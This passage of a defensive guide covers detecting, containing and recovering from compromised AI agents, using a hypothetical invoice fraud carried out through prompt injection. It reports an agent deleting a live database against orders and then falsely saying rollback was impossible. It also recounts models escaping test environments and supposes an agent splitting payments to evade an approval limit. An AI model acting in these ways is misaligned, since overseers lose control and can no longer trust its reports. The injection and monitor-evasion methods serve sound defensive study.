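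The detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Google's Gemma 4 models, reviewing steps without any examples to learn from, scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones. The reviewers also cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. The bad steps were ordinary errors, not attacks. The reviewers were also open models that trail the best ones, so a stronger reviewer may well do better.

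### G-Safeguard

Other methods treat the team of agents as a network and look at how suspicious content moves through it. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known detector of this type, which works in rounds.

1. After each round of messages, it draws a graph with a node for every agent and an edge for every connection that the agents used.
2. A small language model turns each agent's output, and each message, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
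3. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages. An agent's score thus depends on its neighbours as well as on its own words.
4. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
5. The system removes the outgoing connections of every agent it has flagged, so their messages don't reach anyone in the next round.

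The researchers trained the network on examples in which the attacking agents were labelled. In one kind of test, they told some agents to spread wrong answers to quiz questions. In others, they used hostile tool results or false entries in an agent's memory. They measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer. The table gives the results after three rounds for agents running on GPT-4o mini and connected in a chain.

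| Attack | No defence | With G-Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers to common-sense questions | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Hostile tool results | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| False memory entries | 18.1% | 10.0% |

In the common-sense test, 29.1% of agents were wrong or malicious before they had exchanged any messages. G-Safeguard stopped the attack from spreading but did little about those agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

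The detector also worked on larger teams. After training on teams of eight agents, it cut the share of bad agents in a team of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts, for example 29.2% against 20.8% in a chain.

### BlindGuard

Companies rarely have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector only on normal behaviour.

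1. BlindGuard turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers, and combines it with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team.
2. During training, it adds random noise to some agents' numbers to create artificial misfits.
3. It learns a representation in which normal agents end up close together and the misfits far away.
4. In use, it scores each agent by how little it resembles the others.
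5. It flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their connections.

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUC, with GPT-4o mini behind the agents.

| Test | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of attack in G-Safeguard's training data | 0.94–1.00 | 0.60–0.94 |
| A kind of attack new to both | 0.60–0.64 | 0.73–0.79 |

Labelled examples of past attacks help a lot if the next attack is similar. Against a new kind of attack, G-Safeguard did only a little better than guessing. BlindGuard did better, but a score in the seventies still means many mistakes. It added about two seconds to three rounds that took half a minute.

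BlindGuard also remained effective against two attempts to evade it. In one, a compromised agent imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a false one, and AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84. In the other, one compromised agent said something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. With BlindGuard, the attack's success rate after three rounds was between 17% and 19% in chain, star and random layouts, slightly below the 20% with G-Safeguard.

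The flagging step is the least realistic part. Every test had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard flagged exactly three. With the same setting, it would cut off three of the invoice company's four agents even when none was compromised. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which lets the number of flagged agents vary. It worked about as well in five of eight tests and clearly worse in the other three. In the star layout, memory attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time with the threshold, compared with 9.3% when BlindGuard always flagged three agents.

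### Detectors from 2026

Several newer methods refine the same idea. *INFA-Guard* (2026) separates attacking agents from the agents they have infected, so that a team can block the attackers and restore the infected agents. At the invoice company, this would distinguish the reader agent, which took in the hidden text, from the records agent, which only accepted the report. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for signs of compromise in a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, because the attacks it tests copy the format and style of harmless requests. But a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

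*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most complete of the new systems, examines jobs rather than agents. It turns each job into a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a plan, a tool call or a message. The edges show the order of the steps, who delegated to whom and where data flowed.

Skynet learns only from harmless jobs and slightly broken copies it makes of them for contrast. In a broken copy, an agent might do a different agent's work, a value might come from an unusual source, or a step might repeat too many times. Skynet then sorts the harmless jobs into 150 typical patterns and flags any new job that is far from all of them. When the researchers used one pattern instead of 150, the share of bad jobs Skynet caught fell by about a third.

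Skynet caught 89% of 808 bad jobs from three public collections, with a false alarm rate of 0.89%. It caught all of them in two collections and 83% in the third. Guardian, an earlier network method, had a lower false alarm rate (0.18%) but caught only half of the 808. Skynet took a tenth of a second or less per step on average, so it could run while a job is in progress.

Skynet did noticeably worse on indirect prompt injection, because those jobs look most like harmless ones. That weakness matters more to the invoice company than Skynet's average performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding checks that read the content. Skynet might still have caught the Dalby Paper fraud, since a job that starts with an invoice and ends with a new bank account would be unusual, but that is a guess.

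Skynet raised five false alarms in 562 harmless jobs, so its true false alarm rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 2%. The harmless jobs, mainly text games, a simulated web shop and simulated science tasks, came from a different source than the bad ones. Skynet may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart, which would make it look better than it is.

### What laboratory attacks leave out

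In the tests of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, the agents mostly discuss the same question, so an agent that argues for a wrong answer stands out. The invoice company's agents all do different jobs, so the payment agent's messages never resemble the reader agent's, and a detector that looks for outliers has nothing to compare them with.

The laboratory attackers are also more persistent than the reader agent. Researchers make them malicious at the start, and they push the false answer in every round. The reader agent sent one false sentence and then went back to reporting invoices correctly, so there may be nothing left to find by the second round.

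Detectors' rankings can also change with the task. When Ma and colleagues tested detectors on the escape-room teams, G-Safeguard scored 0.83 with full training labels, but XGBoost, a general-purpose method that ignores the network, scored 0.88. Among the detectors that learned only from normal steps, DOMINANT did best, with 0.70, although it had lost most of its comparisons with BlindGuard in the tests by Miao and colleagues. Mistakes by agents running on DeepSeek-R1 were also generally easier to detect than mistakes by agents running on the GPT models.

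Some tests of attack detectors are easier than they look because the same tasks appear in the training and test data, so a detector can recognise the task instead of the attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate and recommends this as the standard. A company evaluating a commercial detector should ask whether the vendor also tested it on separate tasks.

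### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even a good detector can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice company has grown, its agents exchange 50,000 messages a day, and 5 of them are hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile messages and has a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will produce

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alerts and 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false ones.

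Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The table shows how this share changes with the false alarm rate, and assumes that an employee needs five minutes to check each alert.

| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 4.5 hours |
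| 0.01% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% | 48 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need five or six people to review alerts full-time, and they would soon start dismissing alerts unread, like the reviewers who approve nearly every request. At 0.01%, about half the alerts are real and one person can handle them in a morning. Catching 99% of hostile messages instead of 90% would barely change the workload or the share of alerts that are real.

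Published results make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice because the test data contain so many attacks. About 20% of the steps in *MAADBench* are bad, roughly 2,000 times the share of hostile messages in this example. Skynet's test data contain more bad jobs than harmless ones, and 99% of its alerts were correct. If only 5 jobs in 50,000 were bad, about 1% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

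Few laboratory tests are large enough to show a false alarm rate of 0.01%. To be reasonably sure of that rate, a researcher would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. The invoice company has that many within a day. It can run a new detector silently for a week, count the alerts and check a sample of them before anyone relies on it.

Passing one detector's alerts to a second detector also helps. Suppose a cheap detector sends its 500 or so alerts to a model reviewer, which confirms 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. About 4 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. Even if the reviewer costs a hundred times as much per message, the total cost only doubles, because it reads one message in a hundred. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If a well-written injection gets past both, the second detector only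 removes false alarms.

The easiest way to improve detection is to monitor fewer things. A hostile message costs the company money only if it leads to a consequential action, and there aren't many of those. If the company makes 300 payments a day, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate that checks only payments produces three false alerts a day. If the company changes five bank accounts a month, a person can check each change without a detector. A sensible order of priority would be changes of bank account, then payments, then changes to agents' permissions, then anything that leaves the company.

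The drawback is that the team learns of an attack late, perhaps seconds before the payment. It therefore needs an alert that can hold the payment while somebody investigates, and it needs to prepare the rest of its response in advance. The team should still log messages that lead to no consequential action, so that it can search them if something else goes wrong.

### Tracing a fault to an agent and a step

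An alert usually shows where a problem became visible. In the invoice fraud, that would be at the records agent or the payment agent. If the team repaired only those two, the reader agent would still be vulnerable to the next fraudulent invoice.

Finding the origin of a failure automatically is hard. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Language models then tried to identify both from the logs. The best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than picking at random.

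Later work by Ma and colleagues supports this. They studied chains in which one mistake led to others. Compared with similar mistakes that occurred alone, detectors caught the first mistake in a chain slightly less often but generally caught those in the middle more often, by up to 12 percentage points. Errors seem to become more visible as they accumulate. Checking the final result isn't enough either, because between 8% and 30% of the failed steps, depending on the model, belonged to puzzles that the agents solved anyway.

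*PropGuard* (2026) scores every agent in every round, has a model follow suspicious messages through the network, and then looks back for the earliest harmful message from each agent. In a worked example with eight agents, it found all three attackers and accused nobody else, though one example can't show how often the method works. In the first round the attackers scored 1 and the honest agents 0. Two rounds later the honest agents had absorbed the false claims and scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so a team that looked only at the last round would have suspected everybody.

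The provenance record makes the invoice case much easier than these results suggest. The payment's record points to the supplier file, the supplier file's record points to message 48211, and that message leads to the reader agent's report and email 7719. Ordinary code can follow these links in a fraction of a second without any judgement. The models in the attribution studies had to work out from a transcript which decision was the mistake. A company will still have to do that when the bad value is a judgement rather than an account number, or when the agents made an error without any attacker.

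### Monitors that share the agents' weaknesses

A model that reviews the log can be misled by the same hidden text that misled the reader agent, especially if both are the same model. The attacker can also add a line addressed to the reviewer.

One remedy is to keep free text away from the monitor. Skynet uses fields such as an agent's role, the type of action, the tool and the status, which leave an attacker little room for persuasion. But a monitor limited to these fields can't detect an attack that shows only in the text, which probably explains part of Skynet's trouble with indirect injections. The invoice company could use both a rule that checks only the fields of the provenance record and a model that reads the text. Either could raise an alert, but the model should not be able to cancel the rule's alert.

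All of these monitors depend on the log. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tamper with the records that Skynet reads, but a company has to ensure this itself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against one another. For payments, a company can check the gateway's log against the bank statement. If the statement lists a payment that the gateway never logged, an agent has found a way around the gateway.

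A statement of account from Dalby Paper would expose the fraud, because it would list the €18,400 invoice as unpaid. The fraud wouldn't show up on the bank statement, which would match the log's record of where the money went. The company could request a statement of account from its largest suppliers every month, and from any supplier within days of a change to its account.

### Testing the monitor with planted events

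If a monitor never raises an alert, the system may be safe or the monitor may be broken. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA treat validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. They also advise organisations to run drills that cover detection, and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. More detailed guidance may take a while, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

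The invoice company can test its monitor by staging an attack. Once a week, an employee emails an invoice from an invented supplier, with hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank account. The new account belongs to the company, so it loses no money if a payment goes through. The team then checks whether the alert went off, how long it took, and whether the person on duty read it, since alerts could be going to a former employee's mailbox.

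The test should enter through the real mailbox and pass through the real agents, because feeding a fake record straight into the detector would not reveal that a gateway had stopped logging. To catch the same failure, the company also needs a simple alarm that goes off when an agent that normally produces records every few minutes has produced none for an hour.

A monitor that catches 20 planted attacks out of 20 could still be missing almost 14% of similar attacks. If it catches the same hidden sentence every week, it may detect only that sentence, so the employee should change the wording, the supplier and the route, and sometimes plant the false account in a bank statement or a tool result.

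Planted events should also be hard to recognise as tests. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour when they appear to be under evaluation. If every test invoice comes from "Test Supplier Ltd" on a Monday morning, an agent, a reviewing model or the employee on duty could treat it differently from a real one. Only the person who plants the invoice and one colleague who can stop the exercise need to know the date.

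## What should happen once a compromised agent is found?

Suppose the invoice company has a working monitor, but its agents still have their original permissions. On 14 May at 10:42, the records agent saves the fraudster's bank account as Dalby Paper's. On 16 May at 14:10, the security team gets an alert that the payment agent has just sent €18,400 to a recently changed account. At 17:00 the agent will pay a second Dalby invoice, for €6,200.

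The team should work in roughly this order:

1. Judge how serious the incident is.
2. Pause or isolate the agents involved.
3. Revoke their credentials and any they passed on.
4. Preserve the evidence.
5. Find every agent, memory entry and record that used their output.
6. Restore a clean state.
7. Test the repaired system.
8. Resume with narrower access.
9. Report the incident.

Somebody should phone the bank within minutes, without waiting for the earlier steps in the list, because a recall is much more likely to succeed before the fraudster moves the money on.

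Few companies seem to have a plan like this for their agents. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that not many organisations have updated their incident playbooks for AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, has a similar impression. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), he warns that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans.

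### Judging severity

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, ranks incidents by severity, "blast radius" (how far the harm could spread), regulatory exposure and effect on customers.

The damage a compromised agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. Containing a reader agent that can only report invoices is less urgent than containing a records agent that can redirect payments to any supplier. The loss so far is a poor guide to urgency. A loss of €18,400 may be tolerable, but every later payment to Dalby will also go to the fraudster, who may have changed other suppliers' accounts too.

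NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to set severity criteria in advance, but lists severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, the invoice company has to write its own criteria. It could start by asking whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone can reverse it. Another payment is due within three hours and may be impossible to get back, so the team should contain the incident before investigating.

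### Graded containment

Containment means cutting off a compromised agent's access to stop the harm from spreading. A fooled model may not follow an instruction to stop, so the gateway has to block the agent's calls, which it can do to varying degrees.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every consequential action | Its normal work, at a reviewer's speed | Reviewers get tired |
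| Lower privileges | Part of its work, such as paying suppliers whose accounts are old | The team has to judge which part is safe |
| Read-only mode | Look things up and answer questions | It can still leak what it reads or mislead other agents |
| Isolation | Run, without reaching other agents or tools | Work piles up |
| Full stop | Nothing | Jobs stay half-finished, and short-term memory may be lost |

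By 14:20, the team could have put the records agent in read-only mode, isolated the reader agent and sent incoming invoices to an employee. The payment agent could keep paying suppliers whose accounts haven't changed for a year.

The orchestrator is harder to contain because every job passes through it. It has also read the false report. The team could end its current session and start a new one that runs only routine payment jobs and doesn't load any stored notes.

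If the company stops the whole system after the bank has accepted a payment but before the payment agent has recorded it, the agent may pay again when it restarts. To prevent this, the company can give each payment a unique number and have the bank refuse duplicates.

Stopping one agent also leaves its earlier messages in other agents' prompts, queues and memories. Even if the reader agent were off all afternoon, the payment agent would still send €6,200 to the fraudster at 17:00. Smith (2026) likewise argues in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that containment is still possible, though kill switches don't achieve it.

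Saul (2026) recommends preparing a containment decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. At the invoice company, a complete stop would delay about 300 payments a day. Holding only payments to recently changed accounts would delay a handful and still catch the second Dalby invoice.

### Automatic or human-ordered containment

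Software can hold a payment in a fraction of a second, while an employee first has to see the alert and understand it. But automatic containment also acts on false alarms, and even the payments-only detector from the previous section raises about three a day. Holding only the flagged payment for an hour each time would delay about three suppliers' payments a day, but stopping the payment agent for an hour each time would halt all payments for up to three hours a day, and staff would soon turn the detector off.

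An attacker can also cause shutdowns on purpose. Anyone who knows that hidden text stops the reader agent can email an invoice full of crude hidden text on the last day of every month. This takes almost no effort. The shutdown may also push the company into rushing through invoices by hand, which is when the older kind of invoice fraud works best.

An automatic response should therefore affect only whatever triggered it. The gateway can quarantine an email or hold a payment by itself, but a person should decide whether to stop an agent. An automatic stop is reasonable for an event that is almost never innocent and could be very expensive, such as a payment agent trying to change its own daily cap. Holds also shouldn't expire automatically, or a fraudster could wait for a weekend, when there may be nobody to review them.

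People also need the authority to act quickly. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to name authorised users who can carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. CISA wrote this advice about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, but the advice applies just as well to a company's own agents.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's example division of work, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team is consulted. A company that copies this should let the engineer act before the lawyers reply, at least when the action is a pause that anyone can reverse.

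Responders sometimes have a reason to wait. A joint government advisory, summarised by Security Magazine, lists acting too early as a common mistake because the intruder may notice and change tactics. This matters when an attacker is inside the network and the team doesn't yet know where. Holding a payment reveals much less, since the fraudster sees only that the money is late.

### Revoking credentials

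Containment at the gateway fails if the agent, or a thief, has a key that works somewhere else. The team should therefore revoke credentials in this order:

1. The agent's right to request new tokens. If the team cancels a ten-minute payment token first, the agent can simply get another.
2. The tokens that the agent already holds.
3. The tokens that it passed to other agents or sub-agents.
4. Any password or key that it could read, for example in an email or a log.

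If the receiving system checks only a token's signature and expiry date, it will accept a revoked token until that token expires. The system therefore needs either tokens that expire within minutes or a list of revoked tokens that it checks at every call. Delegated tokens should carry the number of the job they belong to. The team can then add that job to the list and block all its tokens, including those held by sub-agents that nobody knew about.

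The company can do all this only if it knows which credentials exist. Saul recommends cataloguing them in advance, including service accounts, delegation tokens and the trust relationships between services.

Nobody stole a key in the invoice fraud, but the team can't be sure of that in the first hour, and replacing four agents' keys is quick. But new keys wouldn't remove the false account from the supplier file.

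### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The theft of tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales websites, shows how long revocation can take. Customers connected Drift to other services, such as their Salesforce customer databases, and Drift held a token for each connection. The attacker stole these tokens without needing to fool Drift's model. The following timeline comes from accounts published by Salesloft, Google and Cloudflare.

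| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March to June | An attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account, and later reaches Drift's cloud environment and steals customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts through a different Drift connection |
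| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all Drift tokens for Salesforce |
| 26 August | Google's threat intelligence team publishes its findings |
| 28 August | Google warns that other connections are affected, and advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens 12 days after the exports began. The warning to replace the tokens for all other connections came eight days later, although the attacker had used one of those connections on 9 August. A company that discovers one stolen token should assume that the thief has everything stored with it.

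Revoking Drift's access did not disable the other credentials in the stolen data. The attacker searched the data for cloud keys and passwords that customers had pasted into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the exposed data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

### Preserving evidence

Pausing an agent preserves most evidence, but resetting it may not. For example, destroying the reader agent's sandbox after every email also destroys the evidence of what any malware did. The gateway should keep the original email and attachment outside the sandbox, and an alert should stop the automatic reset.

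Before anyone restarts or repairs an agent, the team should copy:

- its current prompt, which contains its short-term memory
- its long-term memory and the supplier file
- messages still waiting in queues
- the sandbox, including its disk and working memory
- the exact version of the model, the prompt template and the tool descriptions

The version matters because a provider may update or retire a rented model before the investigation ends. Even with the right version, rerunning the model on the same email may not reproduce the failure, since its answers vary, so the original log is better evidence than a rerun.

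The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. If investigators ask the records agent why it changed the account, the model will write a plausible answer based on the same poisoned prompt.

CISA recommends practising how to collect disk images, files and memory captures. It also recommends moving logs to a separate protected system, which helps if an intruder tries to remove traces of the attack. In the Drift case, the attacker deleted the export jobs from customers' Salesforce systems, but Google found that the logs of those exports were unaffected. According to Security Magazine, critical logs should be kept for at least one year.

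### Finding everything that used the output

The previous section traced the payment back to email 7719. The team now has to trace forward from the email, using the same provenance records. A short program can do this:

1. Put email 7719 on a list.
2. Add every record that names something on the list as a source.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

The result includes the reader's report, the orchestrator's task, the false account in the supplier file and the payment. It might also include things nobody had thought of, such as a cash forecast that a manager has already used, or a note in the orchestrator's long-term memory that Dalby Paper has a verified new account. OWASP is particularly concerned about memory poisoning in systems where agents learn from one another's conversations.

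The list can become too long. If the orchestrator wrote 140 other tasks in the same session, the false report was in its prompt each time and could have influenced all of them. The team should first use a text search to find and correct the records that contain the false account number. It should then check the remaining tasks in order of consequence, for example by checking a changed payment date before the wording of a reminder.

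The team should also look for related attacks that the links don't reveal. Other emails may contain the same hidden sentence, and other suppliers may have the same new account number.

### Why a restart can repeat the incident

Restarting an agent clears its short-term memory but doesn't change what it reads afterwards, so the fraud can return in at least three ways.

- The supplier file still has the false account. The payment agent starts with a clean prompt, looks up Dalby Paper and pays the fraudster.
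- The team corrects the supplier file but misses the orchestrator's note. The orchestrator notices that the two disagree, treats the "verified" note as newer and asks the records agent to update the file.
- The team corrects both, but email 7719 is still in the mailbox. The reader agent loses its record of what it has already processed and reads the email again.

The team should therefore quarantine the email, then correct every affected memory while all four agents are paused, and only then restart any of them. If the team repairs the agents one at a time while the others run, a false entry can spread back into a memory that was already clean.

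### Four ways to reverse or repair an action

How much the team can repair depends on what the agents did and what the company prepared.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at a particular moment. An undo operation reverses one action exactly, for example by changing an account number from 9027 back to 4410. With delayed execution, the system waits before it carries out an action, so that somebody can still cancel it. A compensating action, such as asking for a refund, offsets an action that can't be undone.

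| What the agent did | Is it reversible? | Best available repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed a bank account in the supplier file | Yes | Undo the change |
| Made hundreds of changes, some of them unknown | Yes, with a recent enough copy | Restore a snapshot |
| Scheduled a payment | Yes, until it leaves | Cancel it |
| Sent a payment | Only if the bank can recover the money | Request a recall and pay the real supplier |
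| Emailed confidential data to a stranger | No | Warn the people affected and replace any exposed passwords |

The saved snapshots have to include one from before the attack. If the company keeps only the last seven nightly snapshots and discovers the fraud after a month, every snapshot contains the false account.

Restoring an old copy also discards genuine work. Suppose the supplier file had 40 changes after the night of 13 May, one of which added the false account. Undoing that one change is quick but leaves any other false entries in place. Restoring the copy from 13 May removes all 40 changes. The safest method is probably to restore the copy and then reapply the changes whose sources are unconnected to the attack, though this takes longer and depends on a good log of the changes.

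Delay is the most useful of the four for payments. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, so the money has gone by the time anyone reads an alert. If the payment tool had held the payment agent's request for a day, the company could still have cancelled the transfer when the 14:10 alert arrived.

Compensating actions usually undo only part of the damage. A correction can follow a false email, but the recipient has already read the first one, and another agent may have acted on it.

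### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. On 18 July, he reported that the agent had deleted the live database, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was starting to automatically separate development and live databases. He also pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click restore.

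Recovery succeeded because the platform kept copies that the agent hadn't destroyed. The agent's false statement could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and started over. The people on duty should know what they can restore, and how, without asking the agent.

The case was also simpler than the invoice fraud. One agent caused obvious damage and the owner noticed quickly, so there was little doubt about which copy was clean.

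### Research on undo and automated response

In 2024, Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, an early undo system for agents. GoEX carries out an action and then lets a person judge the result, because people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. If the person rejects the result, GoEX reverses the action. It can cancel a database transaction, restore the earlier version of a file, or make an opposite call to an online service, such as one that deletes a message the agent posted. For actions without a good reversal, GoEX restricts permissions beforehand to limit the possible damage.

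Undoing a change works best if nothing reads the result before the person has judged it. In a multi-agent system, another agent may read it within a second. If the payment agent has already sent money using the changed supplier file, undoing the change doesn't recover the money.

*STRATUS* (2025) applied undo to a team of agents that repair failures in cloud systems. The agents treat each attempted repair as a transaction. If it leaves the system in worse condition, they undo it and try something else. *STRATUS* reported at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of repair problems, so undo can make agents more useful as well as safer. But a failed cloud repair usually shows up in measurements such as error rates, while the false Dalby account looked normal.

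*AIR* (2026) automates more of the response. Its rules define what counts as an incident and what to do about it. When a check detects an incident, the system guides the agent through containment and recovery, then writes a new rule to block similar incidents. In tests on three types of agent, detection, repair and prevention of repeats each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Letting the agent clean up with its own tools is a security weakness. It makes sense after an accidental error, such as deleting the wrong file, but a compromised agent may still be following the attacker's instructions, so a separate program or a person should do the repair.

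### Testing and resuming

After the repair, the team should send email 7719 through a copy of the system that can't move real money. The number of tests depends on the fix. If the records agent no longer has permission to change bank accounts, a few attempts are enough to confirm that the gateway refuses them. If the only change is a new warning in the reader's prompt, results will vary from run to run. The team would then need 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% sure that the attack now works less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the 59th power is just under 5%), and those runs would test only one wording of the attack.

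The agents shouldn't get their old permissions back, since those permissions made the fraud possible. The company could restart in stages:

1. The reader agent reports invoices in five fixed fields, and an employee compares its reports with the originals for a few days.
2. The records agent can propose changes but not make them.
3. The payment agent pays suppliers whose accounts an employee has checked.
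4. Payments to changed accounts resume last, with a delay and a phone call.

Until then, employees have to pay urgent invoices by hand. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to standardise such fallback modes. Having them in place also makes it easier to keep the agents off for as long as necessary.

The person under the most pressure to clear the backlog shouldn't be the one who decides to restart. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that, under the October 2026 practices, executives should be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, after being informed of the risks. At the invoice company, the finance director could sign off on each stage.

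### Incidents without an attacker

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote those practices after a summer in which AI models escaped from test environments. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. They cover actions that nobody told the agent to take, so they exclude prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. If the payment agent split a €40,000 invoice into two payments to avoid the €25,000 approval limit, and nobody had suggested it, that could qualify.

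Three of the ten practices cover response and recovery: collecting and analysing evidence, shutting down the undesired activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. At the invoice company, if an agent tried to split a payment and the gateway refused it, the attempt would be worth investigating even though no money moved.

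The response differs from the one to the invoice fraud because the agent itself may work around the controls, so blocking a fraudster's email address would achieve nothing. The agencies advise organisations to design security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They also recommend mapping and restricting the ways an agent could persist, including channels for copying a model's weights. The invoice company rents its models, so it would more realistically search for scheduled tasks, extra keys and notes left for other agents.

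NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, although the document mainly addresses a narrower audience. Much of the advice transfers, but after a prompt injection the team also has to deal with the attacker's text, the attacker's other messages and anyone the attacker impersonated.

### Reporting and third-party victims

After the first call to the bank, the invoice company should tell Dalby Paper, the police and its insurer. If the fraud exposed personal data, EU law generally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Early reports should separate what the company knows from what it suspects, because the first account of an incident is often wrong. Google, for example, had to widen its warning about Drift two days after publishing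 it.

Reporting to an authority differs from sharing information with others who could face the same attack. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The invoice company could share the hidden sentence and the fraudster's account number with other companies long before it finishes its formal reports.

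Dalby Paper is a victim too, although it never used an agent. Its invoice is unpaid and a fraudster has used its name. It needs to know what happened, whether the fraudster has its data and when it will get its money.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism seems largely fair. The practices do include creating channels for third parties to report incidents, and one of the ten is to coordinate with affected parties. But these are instructions for the company that runs the agent, and they don't help a victim that has only strange entries in its logs and no idea whose agent caused them.

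NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, though an organisation harmed by someone else's agent may not belong to any of these groups.

### When outside help is busy

In late 2026, the specialist firms that many companies expect to call after an attack may be unavailable. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he called for help were at capacity. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, also reports rising demand, and writes that researchers at Palo Alto Networks warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. CISA says it has responded to numerous incidents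 in which attackers used AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure.

These reports don't establish how long a typical company has to wait. A contract that guarantees a response time would help, but the invoice company should also be able to handle the first day without outside help. Its own staff can hold payments, revoke keys, copy the logs and phone the bank. An outside specialist is more useful later, for example to find out whether an intruder also got into the network.

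Two guides can help with a written plan. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes six sample playbooks, two of them for attacks that plant hostile content in an agent's memory. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide*, published in July 2025, covers generative AI applications more generally. The invoice company would still need to add its own details, such as which employee may freeze payments on a Sunday and where to find the bank's emergency number if the company has also had to shut down its email.

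## How should a security team combine the three kinds of measure?

The invoice company's security team has to decide whether to spend the next month cutting the agents' permissions, building a monitor, or preparing to stop agents and undo their work. Specialists disagree about which should come first, partly because they have different kinds of harm in mind.

### The disagreement over priorities

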